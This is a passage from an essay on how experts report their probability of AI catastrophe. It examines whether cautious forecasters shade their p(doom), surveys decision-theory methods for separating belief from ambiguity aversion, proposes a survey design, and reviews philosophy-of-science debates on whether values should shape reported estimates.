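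The comparison that Kestin and Soares make between these researchers and their audience at Harvard is very different. Before the talk, the audience's mean was 50.5%, which is 34.3 points above the researchers' 16.2% in 2023. For a difference of 0.3 in average α to explain that gap, the average range would have to be

34.3 / 0.3 ≈ 114 points wide,

and no range of probabilities can be wider than 100. Even if everyone in both groups had a range of 0 to 100%, the difference in average α would have to be at least 0.34.

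Kestin and Soares attribute the gap to several other causes. Their audience chose to attend, came from a different population, picked from ranges instead of writing a number, and answered more than two years later. They also asked people to assume that AI development would continue unimpeded, which should raise the answer of anyone who thinks governments might intervene.

Differences in knowledge may also affect the comparison. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that the AI experts who knew least about the ideas behind AI safety research were also the least worried. Learning the arguments may have made the others more worried, or people who were already worried may have looked for arguments. Someone who learns an argument for a high probability but isn't convinced by it might also raise only the top of her range. The probability she reports would then go up even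 if α stayed the same.

### Equal evidence for catastrophe

Two people can also report very different probabilities without differing in caution or in how strong they consider the evidence for catastrophe. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn 2026), the CSET brief that used the die with three unseen sides, works through an example that starts from the initial medians in the eight-week collaboration between sceptics and concerned forecasters. Those medians, 0.001 and 0.25, differ by a factor of 250.

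Lohn describes a forecaster's view with three numbers that add up to one. C is her certainty that catastrophe will happen, N is her certainty that it won't, and I is her ignorance. For the die, C = 1/6, N = 2/6 and I = 3/6. To get a probability, Lohn leaves out the ignorance and compares the evidence on each side:

p = C / (C + N).

This gives 1/3 for the die. Lohn calls C the Belief in an outcome. Its Plausibility is C + I, or everything that the evidence against the outcome hasn't ruled out.

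The sceptics could have the triplet [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned forecasters [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998].

| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty of catastrophe (C) | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe (N) | 0.4995 | 0.0015 |
| Ignorance (I) | 0.5 | 0.998 |
| Probability, C / (C + N) | 0.001 | 0.25 |
| Plausibility, C + I | 0.5005 | 0.9985 |

Both groups have the same very small amount of evidence for catastrophe, but the sceptics also have a good deal of evidence against it. The concerned forecasters have hardly any evidence either way, and what they have is split one to three.

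This explanation depends on ignorance. Both groups use the same formula, which contains no pessimism weight, and neither group raises or lowers its number to avoid a mistake. A cautious person and a reckless one with the same triplet would therefore report the same probability. The groups still disagree about the facts, because the sceptics think they have strong reasons to expect survival and the concerned forecasters don't. Exchanging evidence could bring their answers closer.

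Alpha-maxmin would give different results for the same triplets. Suppose each group treats the interval from its Belief to its Plausibility as a credal range, and both have α = 0.25. The concerned forecasters would still say 25%, but the sceptics would say about 12.6%, so the gap would shrink from a factor of 250 to a factor of two. If both groups divided their ignorance equally between catastrophe and survival, they would say about 50% and 25%. The factor of 250 arises only because Lohn's formula ignores how much each group doesn't know.

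The formula is also very sensitive to small changes in certainty when a person knows almost nothing. If the concerned forecasters' certainty of no catastrophe rose from 0.0015 to 0.003, their probability would fall from 25% to about 14%, even though their ignorance would still be above 0.996.

Lohn presents these triplets as a mathematical possibility and doubts that they describe the actual groups. The concerned forecasters' argument from past extinctions suggests a higher C, and the sceptics' argument that sweeping changes tend to be slow suggests a higher N. Someone with no ignorance, whose triplet is [0.25, 0.75, 0], could also answer 0.25. Some people may say "probability" when they mean Belief, in which case their 25% is the strength of the evidence for catastrophe and the other 75% is ignorance.

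The brief also acknowledges that different ways of combining experts' triplets give different results, some of them paradoxical. Suppose two experts with independent evidence are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the rest of each triplet is ignorance, their combined Belief in catastrophe is 32%. If the rest is certainty that there will be no catastrophe, the combined Belief is about 3% or 4%, depending on the rule. Averaging their answers in a survey would give 17.5% in either case.

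Experts would also find Belief and Plausibility as hard to quantify as probability. Lohn thinks the results could be less accurate, since analysts have had more practice with probabilities, or more accurate, if people judge a source's reliability better than the truth of its claims. Only a long enough record of actual AI catastrophes could show which is true, and he hopes such a record will never exist.

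## How could a survey measure belief and caution separately?

To tell whether a forecaster is cautious or convinced, a researcher needs to know both ends of the forecaster's credal range and the forecaster's pessimism weight, α. Decision theorists have developed ways to measure these using bets on ordinary events. Most of these bets are useless for extinction, but parts of the methods would still work in a survey that doesn't pay respondents.

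### A bet on doom and a bet on survival

A person's matching probability for an event is the known chance of winning a prize that she values exactly as much as getting the same prize if the event happens. Suppose a researcher offers a forecaster either $100 if an AI catastrophe happens or $100 if she draws a red ball from an urn with 20 red balls out of 100. If she prefers the urn, he replaces some red balls with blue ones. If she prefers the bet on catastrophe, he does the opposite. He stops when she has no preference, and the share of red balls is then her matching probability. For now, this example assumes a catastrophe she would survive, so that she could collect the prize.

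Let m(D) be her matching probability for doom and m(N) her matching probability for no doom. If her range for doom runs from l to u, her range for no doom runs from 1 − u to 1 − l. Under alpha-maxmin,

m(D) = αl + (1 − α)u

m(N) = α(1 − u) + (1 − α)(1 − l).

Adding the two lines, and then subtracting one from the other, gives

m(D) + m(N) = 1 + (1 − 2α)(u − l)

m(D) − m(N) = l + u − 1.

The matching probability for doom minus the one for no doom equals l + u − 1. This difference does not depend on α, so it gives the midpoint of her range whatever her attitude to ambiguity. The forecaster with a range of 2% to 20% and an α of 0.75 has matching probabilities of 6.5% for doom and 84.5% for no doom. The difference is −78 points, so l + u is 22% and the midpoint is 11%.

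Her matching probabilities add up to 91%. The nine-point shortfall shows that she has a range of probabilities and dislikes ambiguity, but the researcher can't tell whether the range is wide and her pessimism moderate, or the range is narrow and her pessimism extreme. A total above 100% would mean that she seeks ambiguity. A total of exactly 100% could come from a single credence or from a wide range whose ends she weights equally.

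Even the midpoint of a respondent's range would be useful. If she answers "15.5%" in a survey and her bets put the midpoint at 11%, she may have added 4.5 points out of caution, or she may think the evidence favours the upper half of her range.

### Why survey answers add up anyway

A survey can't detect caution by asking people for the probabilities of doom and survival and checking whether they add up to 100%, though this would be much easier. A forecaster who shades her answers towards the worse outcome might report 15.5% for doom and 84.5% for survival, which is the same pair that someone who actually believes 15.5% would give.

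When someone bets on an event and then against it, caution lowers both matching probabilities because the outcome she fears changes with the bet. In a survey, doom is the worse outcome whether the researcher asks for the probability of doom or of avoiding it, so caution raises the first answer and lowers the second by the same amount.

Most respondents also know that the two numbers should add up to 100%, and would correct a second answer that didn't fit. The researcher could prevent this by asking half the sample about doom and the other half about survival. If caution were the only distortion, the two averages would still add up to 100%.

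### An urn with a range of its own

Abdellaoui and colleagues learn more by comparing one unknown chance with another. Their urn holds 100 balls, each red or blue, and the player knows only the minimum number of each colour. If at least 2 are red and at least 80 are blue, the chance of drawing red is between 2% and 20%. The researcher looks for an urn that makes the player indifferent between betting on the event and betting on red, and also between betting against the event and betting on blue. The player's range for the event is the range for red in that urn.

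The forecaster values a bet on red from the urn above at 0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 20% = 6.5%, and a bet on blue at 84.5%. She values the bets on doom and survival at the same two amounts. If her α were 0.9, all four values would change, but red would still match doom and blue would still match survival. An urn with a range of 0% to 22% has the same midpoint, but she would value a bet on red from it at only 5.5%. The method fails only for someone with an α of exactly one half, who would accept any urn with the right midpoint as a match.

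The method also assumes that she is equally pessimistic about doom and about the coloured balls in the urn. If her α were 0.8 for doom but 0.75 for the balls, a true range of 2% to 20% would be estimated as 0.2% to 21.8%.

Students in three experiments went through up to 12 rounds of paired choices for each event, then used a slider to confirm or correct the result. The events were the colour of the next chip from a bag, winter temperatures in Paris and Sydney, and marks in a business school's entrance exams. Of the 233 students who finished, 230 had ranges wider than zero on average. The ranges were narrower when students had more information. For bags whose earlier draws had been half green, the median width was 64 percentage points after four draws and 10 after a hundred. For the Paris temperatures, Abdellaoui and colleagues could also calculate α, which had a median of 0.80.

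The students who drew from the bags also stated a single probability for each one. About 77% of these numbers lay inside the range revealed by the student's choices, and on average they were five points below its midpoint. An ambiguity-averse person's matching probability for a prize is also below the midpoint, so this is weak evidence that stated probabilities can shift in the same direction as bets. But the slider for these answers started at zero, which may have lowered some of them, and drawing a green chip is harmless, so the result may not apply to probabilities of AI doom.

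Sessions lasted about an hour, and another 31 students failed the comprehension check. Few AI researchers would complete such a demanding procedure to answer one question.

### An artificial bet that reveals pessimism

A researcher can also measure α separately, using a bet whose range the researcher chooses. Bose and Daripa (2022) showed in *Eliciting ambiguous beliefs using constructed ambiguous acts* that this is enough to identify everything in the alpha-maxmin model.

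The researcher tells the player that her chance of winning a prize is somewhere between 20% and 60%, and says nothing about how he picked it. Suppose she finds this exactly as good as a known 30% chance. Then

20α + 60(1 − α) = 30, and therefore α = 0.75.

He can now calculate her range from her two matching probabilities for the event. He divides the missing nine points by 2α − 1, which is 0.5, and gets a width of 18 points. With a midpoint of 11%, her range is 2% to 20%.

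In an earlier version of the work, Bose and Daripa combined these steps into one. The player reports l, u and α together, and the researcher decides at random whether to pay her based on the part about α or the part about the event. In the part about α, he draws a known chance at random, and her report determines whether she gets that chance or the unknown one. If a false α changes which one she gets, she ends up with the one she likes less. She therefore reports α honestly, and similar reasoning then makes it best to report both ends of her range honestly too.

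When α is close to one half, a small error in measuring it causes a large error in the estimated width of the range. If her α is 0.55 and her range is 18 points wide, only 1.8 points are missing from her total. A researcher who measures her α as 0.60 will conclude that her range is nine points wide, half its true width.

### Splitting tickets between two outcomes

Schmidt (2025), in *Eliciting Ambiguity with Mixing Bets*, uses the way people hedge to look for ambiguity. A player receives lottery tickets and must place each one on or against an event. Suppose that placing them all on doom gives her a 90% chance of a prize if doom happens, and placing them all on survival gives her a 10% chance if doom doesn't happen. The two bets are equally good if the probability of doom is 10%. If she places a tenth of her tickets on doom and the rest on survival, she has a 9% chance of the prize whatever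 happens.

| Choice | Chance of winning, for a credence of 11% | Worst chance of winning, for a range of 2% to 20% |
|---|---|---|
| All on doom | 9.9% | 1.8% |
| All on survival | 8.9% | 8% |
| Split | 9% | 9% |

If a bet on doom breaks even at a probability between 2% and 11%, someone with a single credence of 11% puts all her tickets on doom, while a maxmin player (who maximizes her worst-case expected payoff) with a range of 2% to 20% splits hers. The researcher repeats the task with other odds, and the maxmin player splits her tickets whenever the break-even probability lies within her range.

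This method works much less well for people who are only moderately pessimistic. With an α of 0.75, the forecaster would split only when the break-even probability was between 6.5% and 15.5%, and so would a maxmin player whose whole range was 6.5% to 15.5%. Schmidt acknowledges that the method can't separate belief from attitude under alpha-maxmin. Under some other theories of ambiguity aversion, we can still infer a minimum width for people's ranges from the odds at which they split.

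People who like ambiguity never split, so they look as if they have a single credence. To identify them, Schmidt proposes giving players two choices at each set of odds. In one they can only split or lean towards the event, and in the other they can only split or lean away from it. A player who refuses the safe split both times likes ambiguity. Schmidt's experiment did not include this pair of choices.

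The experiment had 88 students in Frankfurt, who could win €10. In a simplified task with three options, 15% of them split at more than one set of odds when betting on a colour of ball whose proportion they knew. The figure was 40% when they did not know the proportion, 32% when they bet on whether the German stock index would rise in early trading, and 29% when they bet on whether another participant would cooperate or defect in a game. When students could choose any split, their splits were similarly even across most of these events. That supports the assumption that a person has roughly the same attitude to ambiguity about different things.

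But the 15% had no ambiguity to avoid, so some people must split for other reasons. Adeney found in *Motivating Mixtures* that less than 15% of observations fitted a real preference for mixing, while about 75% fitted choices that vary at random. A survey about doom would also need finer odds than Schmidt's, whose break-even probabilities went up in steps of ten points. Steps that large can hardly distinguish a range of 2% to 20% from one of 8% to 12%.

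### Drawing the weights at random

Singh and colleagues consider a decision-maker who pays a forecaster a fixed fee plus a share of whatever he gains by acting on her report. To act on a range, he has to decide how to weight its ends. If she knows he will use the midpoint, reporting "11%" earns her as much as reporting "2% to 20%", so she has no reason to give the range.

A surveyor can give a respondent a reason to report her range honestly by drawing weights at random after she answers. He uses the weights to turn her range into a single number, then pays her according to that number's Brier score. Suppose her honest range is 2% to 20%. She wants the upper end to be 20% in case all the weight falls there, and the lower end to be 2% in case it all falls there instead. Since she doesn't know which weights he will draw, the honest range is her best answer. Drawing the weights at random therefore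 avoids the impossibility result for fixed scores.

The proof assumes that the forecaster evaluates her own prospects with the weights the decision-maker draws. If she kept her own α of 0.75 throughout, she would treat every score as if the probability of doom were 15.5%, and would do best to report 15.5% for both ends of her range. The method therefore works only if she sets her own caution aside, and the decision-maker never learns how cautious she was.

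### When nobody could collect

If the catastrophe is extinction, a bet on doom is worthless at any odds, so m(D) is zero. The bet on survival doesn't measure the forecaster's belief either. Suppose she compares $100 in 2040 if humanity survives with a known chance of $100 on the same date. She can collect either prize only if humanity survives, so however likely she thinks doom is, only a known chance of 100% is as good as the bet. Her matching probabilities are 0% and 100%, the same as those of someone certain that humanity will survive. Paying the known prize immediately would make her choice depend on her impatience, as in Caplan's bet with Yudkowsky.

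Schmidt's tickets have the same problem, because nobody would place any on extinction. The randomised score needs an outcome that someone is alive to record. Of the four methods, only Bose and Daripa's artificial bet can still pay real money, since it has nothing to do with AI and the researcher can settle it the same afternoon. That bet would measure how the forecaster feels about unknown chances of winning a prize. Many people who avoid unknown chances of a gain don't avoid unknown chances of a loss, so the forecaster's attitude to extinction might differ.

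A researcher could also use the full methods on AI events that would leave everyone alive, such as an accident of a given size by 2028. This would show how cautious a respondent is about AI in the near future, but the researcher would have to assume that the respondent is equally cautious about extinction.

Hypothetical choices avoid the problem of payment. Abdellaoui and colleagues point out that some large surveys already ask people to choose between options without paying them, and that people may think differently when asked about bets than when asked for their judgement. For extinction, it makes more sense to compare dangers than prizes. The researcher could ask a respondent whether the present uncertainty about AI is better or worse than a known 10% chance of extinction. If she finds it exactly as bad as a known 15.5% chance, he has learned the weight she gives doom when deciding on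 a precaution. He can't learn her weight for a bet on doom this way, because no sensible choice makes her better off if humanity dies out. Without both weights he can't calculate even the midpoint of her range, so he will have to ask her for the range directly.

### A survey that needs no payment

Stated ranges are good enough for comparing groups when evidence is limited. In the bag experiment, their median width after four draws was 50 percentage points, compared with 48 or 64, depending on the bag, for the ranges revealed by choices. After a hundred draws, stated ranges were much too wide, with medians of 27 and 50 points compared with 10 for revealed ranges. The evidence about AI doom is more like four draws than a hundred. Stated ranges are much less reliable for individuals. The correlation between the average widths of a person's stated and revealed ranges was only 0.23.

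The survey would define one catastrophe and one deadline, and then ask for four things.

1. The respondent gives the lowest and highest probabilities she considers reasonable, or a single number if she has one. The range comes first because people in the dementia survey who began with a number often contradicted it later.

2. She reads how the researcher will use her next answer. He assigns one of three uses at random. Researchers will compare the answers with those of other specialists, or officials will use them to decide how much to prepare for, or reviewers will check them for claims of danger that go beyond the evidence. He has to arrange all three uses, so that nobody reads a false statement.

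3. She gives her best guess of the probability. The wording is identical in every group, so that the use changes and the question does not. (The CSET brief's questions about Belief and Plausibility would be a useful addition, but they ask for different quantities.)

4. She considers several precautions with different costs, such as compulsory safety tests or a five-year halt to the training of more capable AI. For each, she says how high the probability would have to be for her to support it if scientists knew the figure exactly. This is her action threshold. She then says whether she supports the precaution today, given what scientists actually know.

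The thresholds measure caution without relying on her best guess. Suppose her thresholds for three precautions are 5%, 13% and 18%, and she supports the first two today but not the third. She is acting as if the probability of doom were between 13% and 18%. If her range is 2% to 20%, her α is between about 0.61 and 0.89. Her opinion of whether a precaution would work should not distort this estimate much, because it affects both her threshold and her support.

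To compare people with different ranges, the researcher calculates how far up her range each respondent's best guess r falls:

(r − l) / (u − l).

A value of 0 is the bottom of the range, 0.5 the midpoint and 1 the top. Because respondents gave their ranges before they learned the use, and the researcher assigned the use at random, differences in belief can't explain a consistent difference between the groups.

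### Results for and against

If the caution hypothesis is right, people who expect officials to use their answers should report numbers higher in their ranges than people whose answers go only to researchers. People who expect a check for false alarms should report numbers lower in their ranges. These differences should be larger when the ranges are wider. Suppose writing for officials raises the average position in the range by 0.3. The table shows how much best guesses should then rise, compared with what we would expect under two other explanations.

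| Explanation | Single credence | Range 4 points wide | Range 18 points wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caution within a range | 0 points | 1.2 points | 5.4 points |
| Exaggeration to influence officials | A rise | A rise | A rise |
| People report beliefs whatever the use | 0 points | 0 points | 0 points |

The column for single credences matters most because people who give a single credence have no range to move within. If their answers rise as much as everyone else's, the respondents are worried about understating the danger or want to influence policy, and ambiguity explains little of the rise. Answers above the top of a person's own range would suggest the same. Stated widths are unreliable for individuals, so the researcher should compare broad groups with wide and narrow ranges.

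The strongest evidence that caution raises reported probabilities would come from combining the action thresholds with the random assignment of how answers will be used. Among people whose answers go to officials and who give similar ranges, those who would support precautions at a lower probability of doom should also give higher best guesses. This link should be weaker among people whose answers go only to researchers.

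A survey of this kind would be feasible. If positions in the range have a standard deviation of 0.3, about 140 people with ranges in each group would give the researcher an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1. If half of all respondents have a range, the survey would need about 840 people across the three groups, fewer than the number who answered AI Impacts' latest survey.

Failing to find a difference once would not refute the hypothesis. Respondents may not have read the statement about how their answers would be used, so the survey should end by asking them what the statement said. Some respondents may also be so used to giving warnings that they report a number from the upper part of their range whichever group they are in. In that case, the people who act most cautiously should still give numbers closest to the top of their own ranges.

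A large survey would seriously weaken the hypothesis if respondents remembered the stated use and neither pattern appeared. For example, people with a range of 2% to 20% might support precautions as if the chance of doom were 15%, but give a best guess of about 11% whether the answer was for officials, reviewers or researchers. The most cautious of them would also say "11%" as often as the least cautious.

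## Should experts keep caution out of the number they report?

A survey that measured belief and caution separately might show that many experts adjust their p(doom) out of caution, but it wouldn't show that they are wrong to. Since the 1950s, philosophers of science have argued about whether the consequences of a mistake should affect what a scientist reports, and their arguments apply to an expert who has to give a single probability of AI catastrophe.

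### How sure is sure enough?

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists cannot avoid weighing the consequences of being wrong. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner compared the hypothesis that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with the hypothesis that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. A mistake about the drug could kill people, so scientists should demand more evidence for the first hypothesis.

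If wrongly accepting a hypothesis is k times as bad as wrongly rejecting it, a person who wants to keep the expected cost low should accept it only when its probability is above

k / (k + 1).

For the buckles, k might be 3, which gives a threshold of 75%. For the drug, it might be 999, which gives 99.9%. A scientist who is 95% sure of both hypotheses should accept the one about the buckles and reject the one about the drug. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had needed to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction before they exploded it. He was most interested in whether they had consciously considered the problem in that form.

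These are yes-or-no verdicts, whereas a p(doom) is a probability. Rudner anticipated the objection that scientists could report probabilities and leave the verdicts to others. He replied that a scientist who determines that the probability is p has accepted the hypothesis that it is p, so she has still decided that her evidence is good enough.

### One number for many users

Three years later, *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (Jeffrey, 1956) defended the view Rudner had tried to rule out. Jeffrey imagined a batch of polio vaccine that a doctor might give to a child and a vet might give to a pet monkey. To add some figures, suppose the batch has a 97% chance of being safe, and the doctor needs 99.9% while the vet needs 90%. If the scientist declares the vaccine safe, she misleads the doctor. If she applies the doctor's stricter standard and declares it unsafe, the vet throws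 away a vaccine he should have used. If she reports 97%, both can make the right decision.

The same probability can justify very different actions. In *Responsible scientific advice about climate change is not scaremongering*, Pittock contrasts a 10% chance of rain, which may lead someone to take an umbrella on a walk, with a 10% chance of an aircraft failure. A passenger has reason enough to refuse to board at 10%, so nobody needs to raise the figure to 50% to justify caution.

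People who use a p(doom) may need caution in opposite directions. A cautious minister considering a safety law will look at the top of the range, while a cautious investor in a company that profits only from AI accidents will look at the bottom. An expert who tells both "20%", the top of the range, helps the minister and misleads the investor. Jeffrey made a related complaint about minimax, the statisticians' version of maxmin. The least favourable probabilities depend on a person's values, so two people who follow minimax can behave as if they held different beliefs. He accepted that extreme caution is sometimes wise, but said that nobody had explained when.

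Jeffrey admitted that his view had serious difficulties. Physics textbooks, for example, list the laws of electromagnetism without attaching probabilities to them. He considered Rudner's reply one of the most serious difficulties, but answered that accepting hypotheses is not a scientist's job, even when the hypotheses are about probabilities. A forecaster can be 11% confident of doom without first accepting the hypothesis that 11% is correct.

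This answer works only if the expert has a single probability to report. Parker, in *Values and Uncertainties in Climate Prediction, Revisited*, records a comment by the philosopher Eric Winsberg that Jeffrey insisted people always have precise degrees of belief, which their bets can reveal. If Jeffrey was right, an expert can state hers. But the forecaster whose credal range is 2% to 20% has no single probability to report.

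### When a belief does not fit the scale

The philosopher Katie Steele built her defence of Rudner on cases like this. In *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments* (2012), she argued that scientists often have to convert their beliefs into the form their audience uses, such as "medium" or "high" confidence. To choose, they have to consider what policymakers would do after hearing each answer, and how good or bad the results would be. She also appealed to the difference between private and public decisions. That difference matters because what a forecaster tells a minister may change a law, whereas a range she keeps to herself affects no one.

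The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, uses a scale that shows when the problem arises. On this scale, an outcome is "very unlikely" if its probability is 0–10%, "unlikely" if it is 0–33%, and "about as likely as not" if it is 33–66%. A forecaster with a range of 2% to 20% can honestly say "unlikely", because the term covers her whole range. If her range were 20% to 40%, no term would cover it, and she would have to decide whether it was worse to leave out the figures above 33% or those below.

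Most surveys about AI doom ask for a single percentage, which can't express a range. The forecaster could give either end of her range, the midpoint of 11%, or the 6.7% she gets by averaging the two ends on a log-odds scale. Her evidence doesn't favour any of these answers, so Steele is right to this extent.

It doesn't follow that she has to weigh the consequences. She could choose the midpoint because it is easy to calculate or because the survey's instructions tell her to. Parker makes a similar point against Winsberg, who argued that social values determine how modellers build a climate model when the evidence does not settle the choice. Parker replies that modellers may add one physical process before another just because they already have the code for it.

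That defence weakens once the expert knows how people will use her answer. If a law requires safety tests whenever the experts' figure reaches 10%, reporting 11% triggers the tests and reporting 6.7% does not. An expert who knows this and picks 11% for its simplicity has still made a choice with foreseeable consequences. If the organiser told everyone to use the midpoint, he made the choice for them. But nothing in Steele's argument favours the top of the range. An expert who mainly fears losing the benefits of AI could use the same reasoning to report 2%.

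### Counting the same caution twice

If an expert adds a safety margin to her estimate, her reader may add another. Suppose a forecaster's best guess is 11%, but she reports 20% out of caution. A minister who doubles every estimate of danger takes the 20% for her best guess and plans for a 40% chance of catastrophe.

If catastrophe would cost 1,000 units and a precaution would certainly prevent it, the minister is now willing to pay up to 400 units. He approves a precaution that costs 300, which he would have rejected if he had understood the expert's number. She would not have paid more than 200 for it, even at the top of her range. Had she said "11%", he would have planned for 22% and rejected the precaution.

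Margins of caution multiply when several people each add one to the same figure. If an expert, the editor of a report and a minister each raise the figure by half in turn, 11% becomes about 37%.

Another minister makes the opposite mistake. He assumes that experts exaggerate and halves whatever they tell him. When the forecaster reports her honest best guess of 11%, he plans for 5.5%. He then rejects a precaution that costs 80 units, although by her estimate it would prevent an expected loss of 110.

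A reader can't correct each expert's number for caution by finding the right average discount. If all the experts believe the probability is 11%, but half report 11% and the other half report 20% out of caution, their average is 15.5%. The reader would have to multiply that by about 0.71 to get back to 11%. Applying the same discount to individual experts would turn the 11% into 7.8% and the 20% into 14.2%, and both would be wrong. The reader also has no record of past AI catastrophes that would show which experts had raised their numbers.

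An expert who believes the probability is 11% might report 22% if she expects a reader to halve her number. This works until he notices. If he starts dividing by four, she has to report 44%, and if he then divides by eight, she has to report 88%. If he divides by sixteen, she would have to report 176%, which is impossible because a probability can't exceed 100%.

### The better mistake

The case for shading the number upward is strongest when readers ignore small probabilities. A government might act only if experts put the chance of catastrophe at 15% or more. Suppose a forecaster's best guess is 11%, and she estimates that a precaution costing 50 units would prevent an expected loss of 110. If she reports 11%, the government does nothing, and by her estimate the public is 60 units worse off than if she had reported 20% and the government had acted. She knows more about the danger than the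 officials do, and she could reasonably feel a duty to warn them in the only way that works.

Whether this justifies shading depends on why the government chose 15%. If officials are treating 11% as if it were zero, she can correct that openly by telling them that 11% is more than enough to justify the precaution, much as one sceptic in the eight-week collaboration called 1% a high risk. But if they understood the danger and concluded that the precaution would cost 150 units, once they counted lost jobs and delayed medicines, then they disagree with her about costs, and reporting a higher p(doom) would trick them into acting on her view. Shading is easiest to defend when the officials are confused and she has already tried to explain.

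The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected political experts' forecasts for about two decades. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that some experts whose forecasts had failed admitted overestimating a danger, such as the threat from the Soviet Union, but said they had made the right mistake because underestimating it would have been worse. Tetlock took this defence seriously enough to recalculate accuracy scores with allowances for the kind of error experts preferred to make.

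An expert whose predictions run too high can sometimes rightly defend them as caution. If she aims high because understatement is three times as harmful as overstatement, she will overpredict three times as often as she underpredicts, even if she judges the evidence perfectly. But someone who misjudged the evidence can offer the same defence afterwards. Listeners could tell the two apart only if the expert said in advance that she was aiming high, and by how much.

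Climate scientists seem to have understated risks more often than they exaggerated them, although sceptics have frequently accused them of alarmism. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues concluded in *Climate change prediction* (2013) that scientists had underpredicted at least some key features of global warming, particularly in the IPCC's assessments of the physical science. They called this "erring on the side of least drama", and discussed predictions of Arctic ozone depletion and of the possible disintegration of the West Antarctic ice sheet as examples. They suggested that one cause was the value scientists place on restraint, dispassion and moderation.

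A forecast that turns out too low does not prove that anyone deliberately lowered it. The scientists may have reported what they believed and been wrong about the ice. But if professional norms do push experts towards less alarming answers, a forecaster whose range is 2% to 20% will find it easier to report 2%. Her colleagues may call that responsible and call 20% activism, although she would be choosing either number out of fear of one kind of mistake. If a minister who distrusts alarmists then halves her 2%, he will plan for 1%, which is below every figure she considers reasonable.

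### What shading hides

Shading forecasts out of caution also spoils an expert's record. A forecaster is well calibrated if events she gives a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. Suppose she makes 100 forecasts about AI accidents, correctly believes that each has an 11% chance, and reports 20% every time. About 11 accidents will happen, when readers would have expected about 20. They will probably conclude that she doesn't understand the subject, and they may then ignore her warnings about something worse.

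A separate objection is that, in a democracy, voters and their representatives are entitled to decide how much economic growth to give up for safety. If the expert's opinion on that question raises her reported p(doom) from 11% to 20%, a minister who disagrees with her can't take the opinion back out of the number. He has to accept advice that includes her values or do without it. If she instead reports 11% and argues openly for halting AI development, he can consider and reject her argument but still use her estimate.

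She could avoid this by explaining what she has done. Rudner wanted scientists to be precise about their value judgements, and thought that making them unconsciously left part of the scientific method out of control, so his argument doesn't support reporting "20%" without explanation. But if she explains that her best guess is 11% and that she added nine points for safety, readers will subtract the nine points and the shading will achieve nothing.

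Many philosophers who agree with Rudner do not defend exaggeration. Elliott (2011) describes a distinction between direct and indirect roles for values. A scientist may let values influence how much evidence she demands before she accepts a claim, which is an indirect role, but she must not accept a claim because it suits her politics, which is a direct one. By this standard, the forecaster may refuse to rule out 20% until she has very strong evidence against it, since wrongly dismissing a disaster would be so harmful, but she must not say "20%" because she wants a halt.

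### Does reporting the range settle the matter?

An expert can more easily respect the distinction between direct and indirect roles when she reports a range, because she can include 20% without presenting it as her best guess. Betz (2013), in *In defence of the value free ideal*, argues that scientists can avoid value-laden choices by making their uncertainty explicit and wording their findings carefully, as the IPCC does. *To Hedge or Not to Hedge* uses the term "quantitative hedging" for doing this with numbers, and gives the example of American health officials who published confidence intervals for how well vaccines worked.

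But the expert still has to decide where her range ends. The forecaster in the example of Hill's model had three nested ranges and was highly confident only in the widest. A minister with a pessimism weight of 0.75 would act on a different figure depending on which range the forecaster published.

| Range she publishes | Figure the minister acts on |
|---|---|
| 5% to 10% | 8.75% |
| 3% to 14% | 11.25% |
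| 2% to 20% | 15.5% |

If the minister's threshold for supporting a safety law is 10%, the expert's choice of range determines whether he supports it. By Rudner's reasoning, the worse it would be to exclude a probability wrongly, the more confident she should be before she excludes it. An expert who wanted to warn people could also stretch the top of her range to 40%, and the minister would then act on 30.5%.

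One response is to fix the standard in advance, for example by asking every expert for a range that she is 90% confident contains the right figure. Elabbar writes that philosophers generally agree that values must justify standards of evidence, but disagree about whether scientific assessments should vary those standards or keep them fixed and high. A fixed standard is better for comparing forecasters, because a wider range is then more likely to reflect an expert's uncertainty and less likely to reflect her caution. When the goal is to warn a government, there is a stronger case for a standard that keeps unlikely disasters under consideration.

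Parker accepts that ranges reduce the influence of values but may not remove it. A small change in a climate model alters any precise probability scientists calculate from it, but often leaves a broad category such as "unlikely" unchanged. She leaves open whether experts who have done their best to describe their uncertainty also have a duty to consider the consequences of being wrong.

She also warns that experts sometimes publish figures they don't fully believe. The scientists behind a prominent set of 2009 climate projections advised people to use only the probabilities between the 10% and 90% levels. In the same report, they acknowledged leaving out some significant sources of uncertainty. A forecaster who writes "11%" because a questionnaire allows only one number is in a similar position, and readers will take the number more literally than the forecaster does.

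Friedman and Zeckhauser (2018), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making*, recommend distinguishing three things that people call confidence: the range of reasonable opinion, the reliability of the available evidence, and how much new information might change the estimate. In their experiments, each of these separately affected how national security professionals evaluated high-stakes decisions. An expert on AI could therefore publish her three nested ranges, say how confident she is in each, and let the minister choose the one that suits his decision. This keeps Jeffrey's division of labour even when the expert has no single probability. She still has to judge what counts as "highly confident", but the minister no longer has to guess whether a lone "20%" is her best estimate or the highest figure she would take seriously.
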